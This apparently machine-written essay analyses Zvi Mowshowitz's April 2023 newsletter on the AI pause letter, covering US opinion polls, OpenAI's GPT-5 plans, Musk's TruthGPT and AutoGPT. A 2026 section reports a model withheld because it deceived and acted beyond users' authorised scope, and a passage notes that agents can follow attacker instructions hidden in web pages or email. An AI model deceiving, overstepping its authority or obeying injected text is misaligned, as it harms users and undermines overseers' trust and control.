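# Public and Policy Responses to AI Risk in Mid-April 2023: Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things"

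## The pause letter and the newsletter's argument

"AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things" is the 20 April 2023 issue of a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Three weeks earlier, an open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, and some commentators had replied that such a pause was impossible. Mowshowitz thought the news of mid-April was evidence against this view, and that people who had ruled out a slowdown should reconsider. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was not training the successor to its best model, and China's government had drafted rules that seemed likely to slow Chinese developers.

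### The pause letter

The letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found, was already one of the most vocal campaigners for regulating AI. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent AI researchers, and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

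The letter's central request was that every AI laboratory immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. The request covered only the largest training runs (the long and costly computations that produce new models), so companies could go on adjusting, selling and studying the models they already had.

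The letter did not make clear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the day of its release that it did not define a model's power or include a method of verification. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested using compute, the computing power used in a training run, as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold, but it did not give a figure for that threshold.

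During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. A system that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted governments to provide new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, auditing and certification, liability for AI-caused harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption. The institute admitted that all this would take longer than six months.

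The pause letter cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to seek independent review before training new systems, and to agree to limit how fast they increased compute. The signatories agreed and said that point had arrived.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn reported on it on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Pranksters or opponents had added some false names before the institute was ready to publish, and the institute then tightened its checks. By 31 March the total had passed 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and the institute's page now shows 31,810.

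GPT-4, the model that set the threshold, had come out earlier in March. It is a large language model, a system that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write text or code. Narayan, Hu and colleagues, in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*, described it holding human-like conversations, composing songs and summarising long documents. Mowshowitz excerpted OpenAI's announcement of the model in *AI 4*, an earlier issue of his newsletter. OpenAI wrote that a user might barely notice the difference from the previous model, GPT-3.5, in casual conversation, and that the difference showed only once a task became complex enough. It also wrote that GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it had been able to predict accurately in advance.

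"GPT-5" was the name people gave to the presumed successor to GPT-4. Most observers expected it to need a bigger training run and to be more capable, because gains in ability had so far tended to come with larger models and more chips. It would be the next frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of ability at the time, and it was the most obvious thing for a pause to stop. Mowshowitz reckoned that at most four organisations in the world could train anything beyond GPT-4 within the following six months, and OpenAI had just built GPT-4. Whether OpenAI had started on GPT-5 was therefore close to a direct test of whether the leading developer was doing what the signatories wanted nobody to do.

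### Two kinds of objection

Much of the early commentary was critical, as Meyer (2023) observed in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* the day after the letter's release. Some critics thought the signatories had misidentified the danger. The linguist Emily Bender, whose paper on the risks of language models is the letter's first reference, wrote on Twitter that she was worried about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural ecosystem, and that the harms had never been about AI being too powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the letter to feed hype and benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. AI #8 does not answer these critics, because showing that a slowdown is possible does not show that it is worthwhile.

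Other critics, the ones Mowshowitz had in mind, said a pause could not work. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement, which Ng thought would be even worse. The economist Tyler Cowen warned, among other things, about losing to China. The institute's answer to that worry was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. AI #8 records similar objections from April. The media executive Barry Diller thought a pause was impossible because getting people to agree never works, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson endorsed the argument that America cannot slow down while China and Facebook carry on.

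### Mowshowitz and his series

Mowshowitz had been writing about AI for less than two months when the letter appeared. Each weekly issue collects the news, quotes many other people, and adds comments of a line to several pages. *AI 3* says the issues usually begin with material relevant to the present, then turn to "not destroying all value in the universe", and end with jokes. AI #8 has about thirty headed sections. It covers OpenAI, China, opinion polls, proposals for American policy, and AutoGPT, an early AI agent (a program that lets a model repeatedly plan steps, use tools and act on the results with little human input). It also contains a complaint that European legislators were exempting general-purpose AI (models with many possible uses) from their planned law.

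Mowshowitz judges news about AI by its bearing on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. He believes this is the default outcome of building systems smarter than people. His reasoning in AI #8 is roughly that the future belongs to whatever is best at steering events towards its goals, which at present is humans. An AI would not need godlike powers to replace them; being somewhat smarter, faster and cheaper would be enough. Even if researchers learned to make such systems follow instructions perfectly, competing people would set them loose with all sorts of agendas. And most of the ways a powerful optimiser might arrange the world include no living humans.

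If that is right, every year without such systems gives people more time to look for a way out, and delay is good almost regardless of who causes it or why. He says this applies even to Google, whose slowness to release AI products he is willing to attribute to ordinary incompetence. Readers who reject the premise will see the delay as mainly harmful.

Mowshowitz, however, saw little probability of catastrophe from GPT-5, and had thought the risk from training GPT-4 was close to zero. Tallinn, in a podcast interview that AI #8 summarises, put the chance that any given new large model would kill everyone at between 1% and 50%, with 7% as his single best guess. Mowshowitz also did not expect a six-month pause to slow progress much, since OpenAI could use the idle compute to improve GPT-4 and then train a better GPT-5 half a year later.

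In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supported the pause for a different reason. He saw its value as mostly symbolic, because it would show that laboratories can coordinate, and he thought the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody trusts the others to join in. He also thought limits were most likely to hold if they applied to training, because a large run is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment that others can track, whereas almost anyone can build on an existing model. He disliked how the letter grouped job losses and propaganda with the loss of human control, and he feared that its demand for confidence in a system's positive effects came close to an unacknowledged ban.

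### The argument of AI #8

The case he made three weeks later has four steps.

1. Opponents of a pause had said that developers would never slow down and that working with China was impossible.
2. Then the biggest American developer and the biggest foreign rival each did "something not entirely unlike a pause", for internal reasons of their own.
3. Whatever has happened is possible.
4. So people who thought it impossible should revise their view, both of what AI developers will do and of what China will do.

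He hedged the second step ("at least somewhat") and noted that the Chinese rules were a draft open for comment and might change. The larger difficulty is that the fourth step can mean two things. The weaker conclusion is that companies and governments leading in AI sometimes slow down, while the stronger one is that they could *agree* to slow down, each on condition that the others do.

The weak conclusion requires only that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and that Chinese officials were willing to burden their own industry. If so, anyone who had said that such actors will always go as fast as they can was wrong, whatever the actors' motives. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's choice had nothing to do with the pause letter or any related worry about safety; the company was not ready to train GPT-5 in a way that would be useful. He also accepted that none of the Chinese draft reflected concern about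 existential risk and that its main purpose was ideological control.

But few of the critics had denied the weak conclusion. Ng objected that nobody could carry out a moratorium across the laboratories without government force, and Diller objected that people do not reach agreements. A company that happens to be between training runs contradicts neither objection, so here AI #8 answers a cruder argument than the ones it quotes.

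Mowshowitz does have an argument that leads from the weak conclusion to the strong one, though he leaves most of it implicit. If distrust is the main obstacle to an agreement, evidence that a rival has its own reasons to go slowly should reduce that distrust. A government that already wants some restraint also gives up less by promising it. That is why he saw "an eager partner in a negotiation" in the Chinese draft.

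The strength of this argument depends on what OpenAI gave up by holding back. By Mowshowitz's own estimate, a six-month training pause would delay the company's long-run progress by "approximately zero months". Holding back when it gave up so little is poor evidence that OpenAI would do so once it wanted to train. OpenAI would probably have been between runs in April 2023 whether or not it would ever sign an agreement, so being between runs should barely change anyone's estimate that it would sign one. The company's earlier statement that developers might one day need to limit compute together is arguably better evidence for the strong conclusion, and it was public before the letter came out.

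The Chinese draft is more interesting because such rules, if officials enforced them, would hurt Chinese companies. Enforcement would show that the government was restraining its own firms for domestic reasons, but not that it would accept limits as part of a bargain with the United States. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the Chinese military might press ahead regardless.

The polls, company statements and government drafts of that spring bear on both conclusions, and most of them bear harder on the weak one.

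### Dates

- 22 March 2023: the date printed on the pause letter.
- 29 March: the letter becomes public, earlier than the institute had planned, after someone shares the embargoed text on social media. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, links to it at 04:04, and DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) gives that Wednesday as the day of publication.
- 31 March: the institute publishes its answers to critics. Reuters reports that four AI experts are unhappy to find their work among the letter's references.
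- 12 April: the institute follows up with a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.
- Second week of April: China's internet regulator releases its draft rules, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company is not training GPT-5.
- 17 April: Fox News broadcasts an interview in which Musk, who had signed the letter, announces plans for a new AI venture, "TruthGPT".
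- 20 April: Mowshowitz publishes AI #8. On the same day news breaks that Google is merging its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which he covers in the next issue, *AI 9*.
- Late April: the British government announces a taskforce on AI.

AI #8 reports no action by the UK government, whose taskforce came after the issue was published. The closest item is a comment on Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* cover essay about "God-like AI". In *AI 17*, Mowshowitz welcomed Hogarth's appointment to lead the taskforce.

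## What the opinion polls asked and found

Opinion polls can show whether the public would resist an agreement between AI laboratories, though not whether the laboratories could reach one. Mowshowitz found the polls of April 2023 encouraging. Under the heading "Good Use of Polling", AI #8 reported that Americans worried about AI more than asteroids but less than climate change, and that they broadly supported a pause when asked. The comparison of threats came from YouGov, which surveys an online panel that people join by choice.

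### How concerned people said they were

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter became public, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%.

There were reasons to doubt the number. Respondents had just answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another about the pause, which quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". They also had no way to say that AI could not cause extinction at all. After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a follow-up from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens (the earlier sample was of all adults) and changed the design in several ways:

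- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question to after the extinction questions.
- It began with the end of humanity in general: how likely this was within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned people were about it, whatever the cause.
- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity, with "impossible" as a possible answer, and put the question about concern only to people who had not chosen that answer.
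- It asked about eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI.

The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again a total of 46%. Ten per cent thought extinction by AI was impossible. This gives some reassurance that the earlier questions had not created the concern. But YouGov made all its changes at once, so one could have lowered the figure while another raised it.

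The same survey shows a sign of the second kind of effect. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race, 43% were at least somewhat concerned if no cause was named, compared with 66% if the cause was nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity ought to be concerned that humanity will end, so the general figure should be at least as high as the figure for any specific cause. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Naming a threat seems to make people more likely to say it concerns them, and this presumably applies to AI too.

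The table gives the share of people at least somewhat concerned about each threat, and the share who thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. YouGov's article has all the concern figures and most of the likelihood figures. The rest are in 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity* (2023), a radio station's summary of the same poll.

| Threat | Concerned | Think it likely |
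| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 50% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranks fifth of nine threats for concern and seventh for likelihood. Many people evidently think an act of God could end humanity but aren't concerned about it. Asteroids also rate higher for likelihood than for concern.

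Concern about AI was twice as common among adults under 30 (60%) as among people aged 65 and over (30%). Most of this gap may have little to do with AI, since the younger group was also more concerned about human extinction in general, by 62% to 29%. Frequent users of AI tools were more concerned than people who never used them, by 63% to 37%. This may be because using the tools makes people more concerned, or because frequent users are younger.

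### Support for a pause

In its 3 April poll, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, citing "profound risks". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said yes, including 41% of all respondents who supported it strongly, and 13% said no. The question included the signatories' concerns but no arguments against a pause.

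For the follow-up, YouGov randomly assigned each person one of three wordings. A question that didn't mention the letter got 57% support and 22% opposition. The original wording got 61% and 19%. A third version, which added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had enormous social and economic benefits, got 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

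The sample was too small to support that. A thousand people split three ways is about 333 for each wording. With support near 60%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 0.053,

or a little over five points either way, and weighting the sample to match the population normally widens it. The margin on the *difference* between two such groups is larger again, about seven and a half points. The biggest difference YouGov found was four points, so the three results cannot be told apart. They are compatible with wording having no effect, and also with the original version having raised support by ten points.

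The two polls used the same wording, but support for a pause was 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later, while opposition rose from 13% to 19%. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large. The first poll came just after the letter's release, and different questions preceded the pause question in each poll. Oddly, the lower figure came from people who had just been asked about nine ways humanity could end. Whatever the cause, the measured level of American support was not stable even over a week.

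A separate survey found even lower support. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, surveyed 2,444 US adults on 14 April for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to match the US population by age, education, party and other traits. In their question, they described the letter's signatories only as "some" technology leaders and included the opposing view of "other technology leaders". They estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

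Elsey and Moss thought their more even-handed wording might explain the lower support. They also offered a neutral answer, drew on a different pool of people and adjusted the results differently, any of which could also explain it. Across these polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition in every demographic group they examined, and no clear difference between the parties.

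It is less clear what people thought they were supporting. The pause letter covered only the largest training runs, whereas "some kinds of AI development" could refer to almost anything. Neither survey's question specified who would enforce the pause or what its downsides would be.

Other questions from the period show how much a description can shift answers. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had found only 9% expecting more good than harm, after describing AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Elsey and Moss suspected that this phrase encouraged people to imagine something hostile, though their own survey also offered more finely graded answers, which left fewer people in the middle. The two surveys also differed on regulation, despite very similar wording.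 In Monmouth's poll, 55% favoured a federal agency for AI like the one that approves drugs, compared with 70% in Elsey and Moss's.

### Concern, daily worry and a forced choice

Elsey and Moss also objected to the word "concerned". A person who answers "very concerned" may mean that extinction by AI is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. The second reading is a problem because nearly everyone would agree that human extinction is terrible, including people who think it has almost no chance of happening.

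Elsey and Moss measured anxiety with a separate question, which asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so presumably fewer people worried about extinction in particular. Elsey and Moss had no comparable figure for other issues, though, and most people may not worry daily about climate change or nuclear war either.

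Elsey and Moss asked about probability within set time limits. They estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's question had no deadline, so its 44% could include people thinking of the distant future. Respondents might also have played down their fears to avoid seeming unhinged, so Elsey and Moss asked them to guess how many *other* Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said they thought so themselves.

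Finally, respondents picked the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war got 42%, and AI came last of the five named threats with 4%. This result can be consistent with YouGov's 46%, because the 4% counts only people who ranked AI first. Someone who thought nuclear war most likely and AI a close second would count as concerned in YouGov's poll but would not add to AI's share here.

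These answers show that people say they are concerned when someone raises the subject, but otherwise give it little thought. This is decent news for campaigners, since they face little resistance. The answers are weaker evidence that people would insist on a pause, or keep supporting one once opponents started spending money to argue against it.

### From asteroids to climate change

Mowshowitz tried to turn the concern figures into a measure of how seriously the public took AI. He chose two reference points. Asteroid impact stood for a danger everyone agrees is possible but for which nobody should make real sacrifices. Climate change stood for one that society treats as worth massive economic sacrifices. AI #8 put concern at 39% for asteroids, 46% for AI and 62% for climate change, so AI had covered

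(46 − 39) / (62 − 39) = 7/23 ≈ 30%

of the distance. Counting only the "very concerned", he got 21%.

The figures for asteroids and climate change do not match the ones YouGov published. YouGov's article has 37% for asteroids and 52% for climate change, and with those numbers the result doubles:

(46 − 37) / (52 − 37) = 9/15 = 60%.

AI #8 also ranks the threats in an order that matches neither YouGov's list by concern nor its list by likelihood. Mowshowitz wrote that people were less worried about AI than about an act of God, but YouGov found more concern about AI (46% against 42%). On likelihood, an act of God ranks above AI, but so do asteroids, which Mowshowitz placed below AI.

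Even with the right inputs, the calculation is fragile. The scale is only 15 points long and the poll's margin of error is about three, so moving AI's figure alone by three points either way gives results from 40% to 80%. If likelihood is used instead of concern, the scale doesn't work, because AI, at 44%, falls below both asteroids at 50% and climate change at 53%. The climate figure also varies between surveys. In a later YouGov survey about the environment, *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*, only a quarter thought it likely that climate change would cause human extinction, about half the share in April 2023.

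A more serious problem is that the share of people who are concerned does not show how much any of them would give up, and YouGov's question did not mention sacrifice. If the scale did measure willingness to sacrifice, the same arithmetic would imply that Americans in 2023 were a third of the way to making massive economic sacrifices to guard against an act of God, and were ready to do nearly twice as much about nuclear weapons as about climate change.

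Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a later survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, so only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a priority. Mowshowitz presented his calculation as just "one way to think about this", and it was probably right as a rough statement that AI worried people more than a curiosity but less than a political cause.

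### Whether public opinion should count

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the public's support for a pause with "Thank goodness for elites who frequently ignore public opinion." Mowshowitz quoted the line in AI #8 and wrote that in almost all situations he shares Hanson's position on regulation and on ignoring public calls for it. But he argued that the opponents of regulation were the doomers in this debate. As he described it, they believed that ordinary laws and practices would destroy most of the future's value unless elites overrode the public, or that heeding the public meant losing to China, while his own side agreed with the public that the danger was failing to take precautions.

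This is a fair point against anyone who uses "doomer" as an insult, but it does not answer Hanson. If the public is usually a poor judge of regulation, Mowshowitz needs a reason to think AI is an exception, and a poll cannot provide one. His reason is the argument about existential risk, whose strength does not depend on the polls. Hanson could also point to the evidence that most people had barely thought about the matter. Elsey and Moss themselves warned of "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked.

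The polls are more useful for judging political feasibility. An American politician who backed a pause in April 2023 would have had more voters in favour than against. That suggests a slowdown was not politically unthinkable, but it does not address Ng's and Diller's doubts about whether a pause could be agreed and enforced.

### Later polls

Mowshowitz wrote that it would be good to track these results over time. The best way is to follow a question whose wording has stayed the same, such as YouGov's repeated question about how concerned Americans are that AI will end the human race.

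| Fieldwork | Sample | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | | 36% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 45% |

The November 2023 figures are from YouGov (2023), the 2024 figure is from MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, and the latest is from YouGov (2026). The answer was almost exactly the same after three years, although AI had improved enormously. The fall to 36% in late 2024 is larger than sampling error would usually produce, but the surveys differed in what else they asked, and a single low reading is weak evidence. In 2026 the extinction question came last, after questions about deepfakes, lost jobs, machine consciousness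 and deadly force, which could easily have raised concern.

In the 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 63% for misleading deepfakes. Even the reinforcement of social biases, the lowest item on YouGov's list of 15 harms, got 37%. Three quarters of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less, so people can evidently want AI regulated without having extinction in mind.

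British opinion moved more, though on a different question. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported that, after six years of polling, the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by ten points.

All of these surveys came before September 2026, when the danger of extinction from AI became a major news story in the United States. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. A CBS News poll that month found that Americans leaned towards slowing AI down but not stopping it. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% said AI was moving "too fast".

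Comparing that 64% with the 51% to 69% who supported a pause in 2023 doesn't show that opinion has held steady. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause, perhaps because they expect other countries to ignore it. The drop from YouGov's 44% who thought extinction by AI likely in 2023 to Jain's 27% in 2026 also doesn't show that people have become calmer. YouGov questioned adult citizens about nine ways for humanity to end, and Jain's figure comes from registered voters in a different survey.

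## What companies said and what testers found

AI #8's claim that OpenAI had more or less paused rested on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive. Such a remark is easy to make, so its value as evidence depends on what OpenAI did afterwards and what it gave up. The newsletter also reported some early tests of GPT-4. These matter because if clever software could turn GPT-4 into a capable agent, AI would keep advancing even while nobody trained a larger model.

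### Altman on GPT-5

On 13 April 2023 Altman spoke by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the AI researcher Lex Fridman asked him about the pause letter. Altman said an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," Gizmodo quoted him as saying, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. He added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

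OpenAI was still busy, so Mowshowitz thought a pause would barely delay it. Some of his readers doubted that the lack of a new training run was news. One pointed out in the comments that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were three years apart, so nobody should have expected a new run a month after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had kept training and adjusting GPT-3 throughout those years, and would presumably do the same with GPT-4. The reader also thought a later start might make the eventual jump larger, because the designers could first learn from a thousand different uses of GPT-4.

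The record supports these readers. On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", which it did not name. It released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025) and GPT-5 on 7 August (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 and the new era of work*, 2025). GPT-5 came about 29 months after GPT-4, which had come nearly three years after GPT-3, so by this crude measure OpenAI got slightly faster.

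As far as outsiders can tell, Altman's statement was true, and he conceded nothing by making it. A six-month pause beginning the day he spoke would have ended seven months before OpenAI announced the new training run. The main uncertainty is what the pause would have covered. The letter's threshold was vague, so it is unclear whether the pause would have stopped GPT-4o, another new model, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

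### The end of giant models

Altman also said at the event that "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models", and that OpenAI would improve models in other ways. He meant parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model. The Decoder reported that he compared the obsession with parameter count to the race for faster clock speeds in 1990s and 2000s chips, but said the counts might still grow. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, noted a likely financial motive, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million.

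OpenAI did build another very large model, GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest yet. It credited the improvement to scaling up pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. But the extra size helped less than a new method did. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering, scored 87.3%.

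OpenAI later went in the direction Altman had described with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Each full generation had previously used about 100 times more than the last. The saving came from new techniques in post-training, the later stage that adjusts a model's behaviour and now includes training it to reason. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance.

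Mowshowitz wrote in AI #8 that he was counting on scale as an "enforcement enabler", because large training runs are easy to find. He worried that progress would shift to better algorithms that might leak, which would make a pause harder to enforce. A compute limit set at GPT-4.5's level, for example, would have allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

The shift may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute again, once the easy gains from post-training ran out. Altman has also changed his emphasis. He told a Stanford audience that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. This does not strictly contradict what he said in 2023, since a company can scale up data or reasoning without adding parameters.

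### Musk and TruthGPT

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and was planning a competitor to OpenAI by mid-April. Meyer wrote on 18 April that Musk had reportedly incorporated a company called X.AI and bought thousands of Nvidia chips to build a language model. The company's Nevada filing was dated 9 March, before the letter came out. On Fox News, Musk called the project "TruthGPT" and argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would spare humanity because humanity is an interesting part of it.

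Mowshowitz was appalled, and answered that human flourishing is very unlikely to be the *most* interesting arrangement of matter available to such a system. He also saw a pattern of people founding labs because they distrusted the existing ones. Musk had helped start OpenAI because he was alarmed by Google, people unhappy with OpenAI had left to start Anthropic, and now there would be another lab.

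Musk dropped the TruthGPT name and announced the company as xAI in July 2023. It released the chatbot Grok that November and is now the AI division of his rocket company, SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, one of xAI's later models, cost around $500 million to train, slightly more than its guess for GPT-4.5.

Musk gave up nothing by signing the letter, and a pause might have helped him. He had no model close to GPT-4, so a pause would have held back his rivals while he caught up. Whether he signed for that reason is unknown. He did not break a promise by racing, because the letter called for all laboratories to stop together and none did. Someone can sincerely want a joint pause and still race when there isn't one. But the episode suggests that signing such a letter is weak evidence of what a person intends to do.

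### Holding back in 2026

OpenAI gave a better example of restraint three years later, on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI held the model back because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

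Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had presented the previous model as the company's most aligned, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developers and users intended. A new test measured how often a model exceeded its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. The next version then fell short on much the same kind of behaviour.

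Unlike Altman's remark in 2023, this decision meant a loss for OpenAI. The company had already paid to train the model, and Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected a major improvement at doing tasks without human help. The loss was modest, though, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and two other new models from the week before, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers probably waited about a month longer than planned.

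The case is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes hold back a finished product for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about the kind of pause the letter requested, because OpenAI acted alone and withheld a release after training had ended.

Statements by company leaders that year bear more directly on an agreement. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Altman had dismissed the idea of a pause in 2023, so this was a real change in what leaders would say. Apart from the lawsuit, it had few consequences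 for them. OpenAI, for example, kept releasing models that autumn.

### AutoGPT

Many programmers were busy with AutoGPT in April 2023, though the laboratories' plans attracted most of the attention. AI #8 quotes Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, who noted that AutoGPT had 74,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, more than the 65,000 for PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. A star is a bookmark, so the count measures interest in the program, not whether it works.

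AutoGPT is a wrapper, ordinary software around a model that someone else has trained. It runs a loop:

1. The user gives a goal, such as researching a market and writing a report.
2. The program sends GPT-4 the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
3. GPT-4 writes a plan and picks a next action, perhaps a web search or a piece of code to run.
4. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and returns to step 2, until GPT-4 declares the goal met or the user stops it.

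Fan found that this worked for certain simple, well-defined tasks but was unreliable most of the time on harder, more useful ones. One possible reason is that errors accumulate as the loop repeats. If each step goes right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, a 20-step job succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. At 99% per step, the probability rises to 0.82. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice some mistakes and recover, but it shows how a small gain in reliability per step can make an impractical agent usable.

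The software developer Simon Willison warned that an agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or email it reads. Fan worried about giving the program access to his disk.

Fan blamed GPT-4's limits and doubted that cleverer prompting could overcome them without access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) and further training. Mowshowitz wasn't persuaded. He wrote that people had tried only basic things so far, and that although the core model might not be up to the task, there was plenty he would try before giving up.

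This dispute matters for a training pause. AI #8 endorses Samuel Hammond's distinction between "vertical" progress, which means bigger and stronger models, and "horizontal" progress, which means using existing models throughout the economy. Hammond wanted to slow vertical progress, where he saw the existential risk, and speed up horizontal progress. That approach works best if Fan was right, because then wrappers alone cannot produce anything very dangerous.

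### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was testing a narrower ability with block puzzles. The model gets a starting arrangement and a target arrangement, and must list the moves that lead from one to the other, lifting one uncovered block at a time. Conventional planning programs can solve all of these puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 30%, compared with 5% for earlier models.

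Kambhampati then disguised the puzzles by replacing their terms with unrelated words, so that picking up a block might become "attacking" it. This did not change the structure of the rules or solutions and would not affect a conventional planner, but GPT-4's score fell to 3%. He concluded that the model was mostly matching patterns from its training data.

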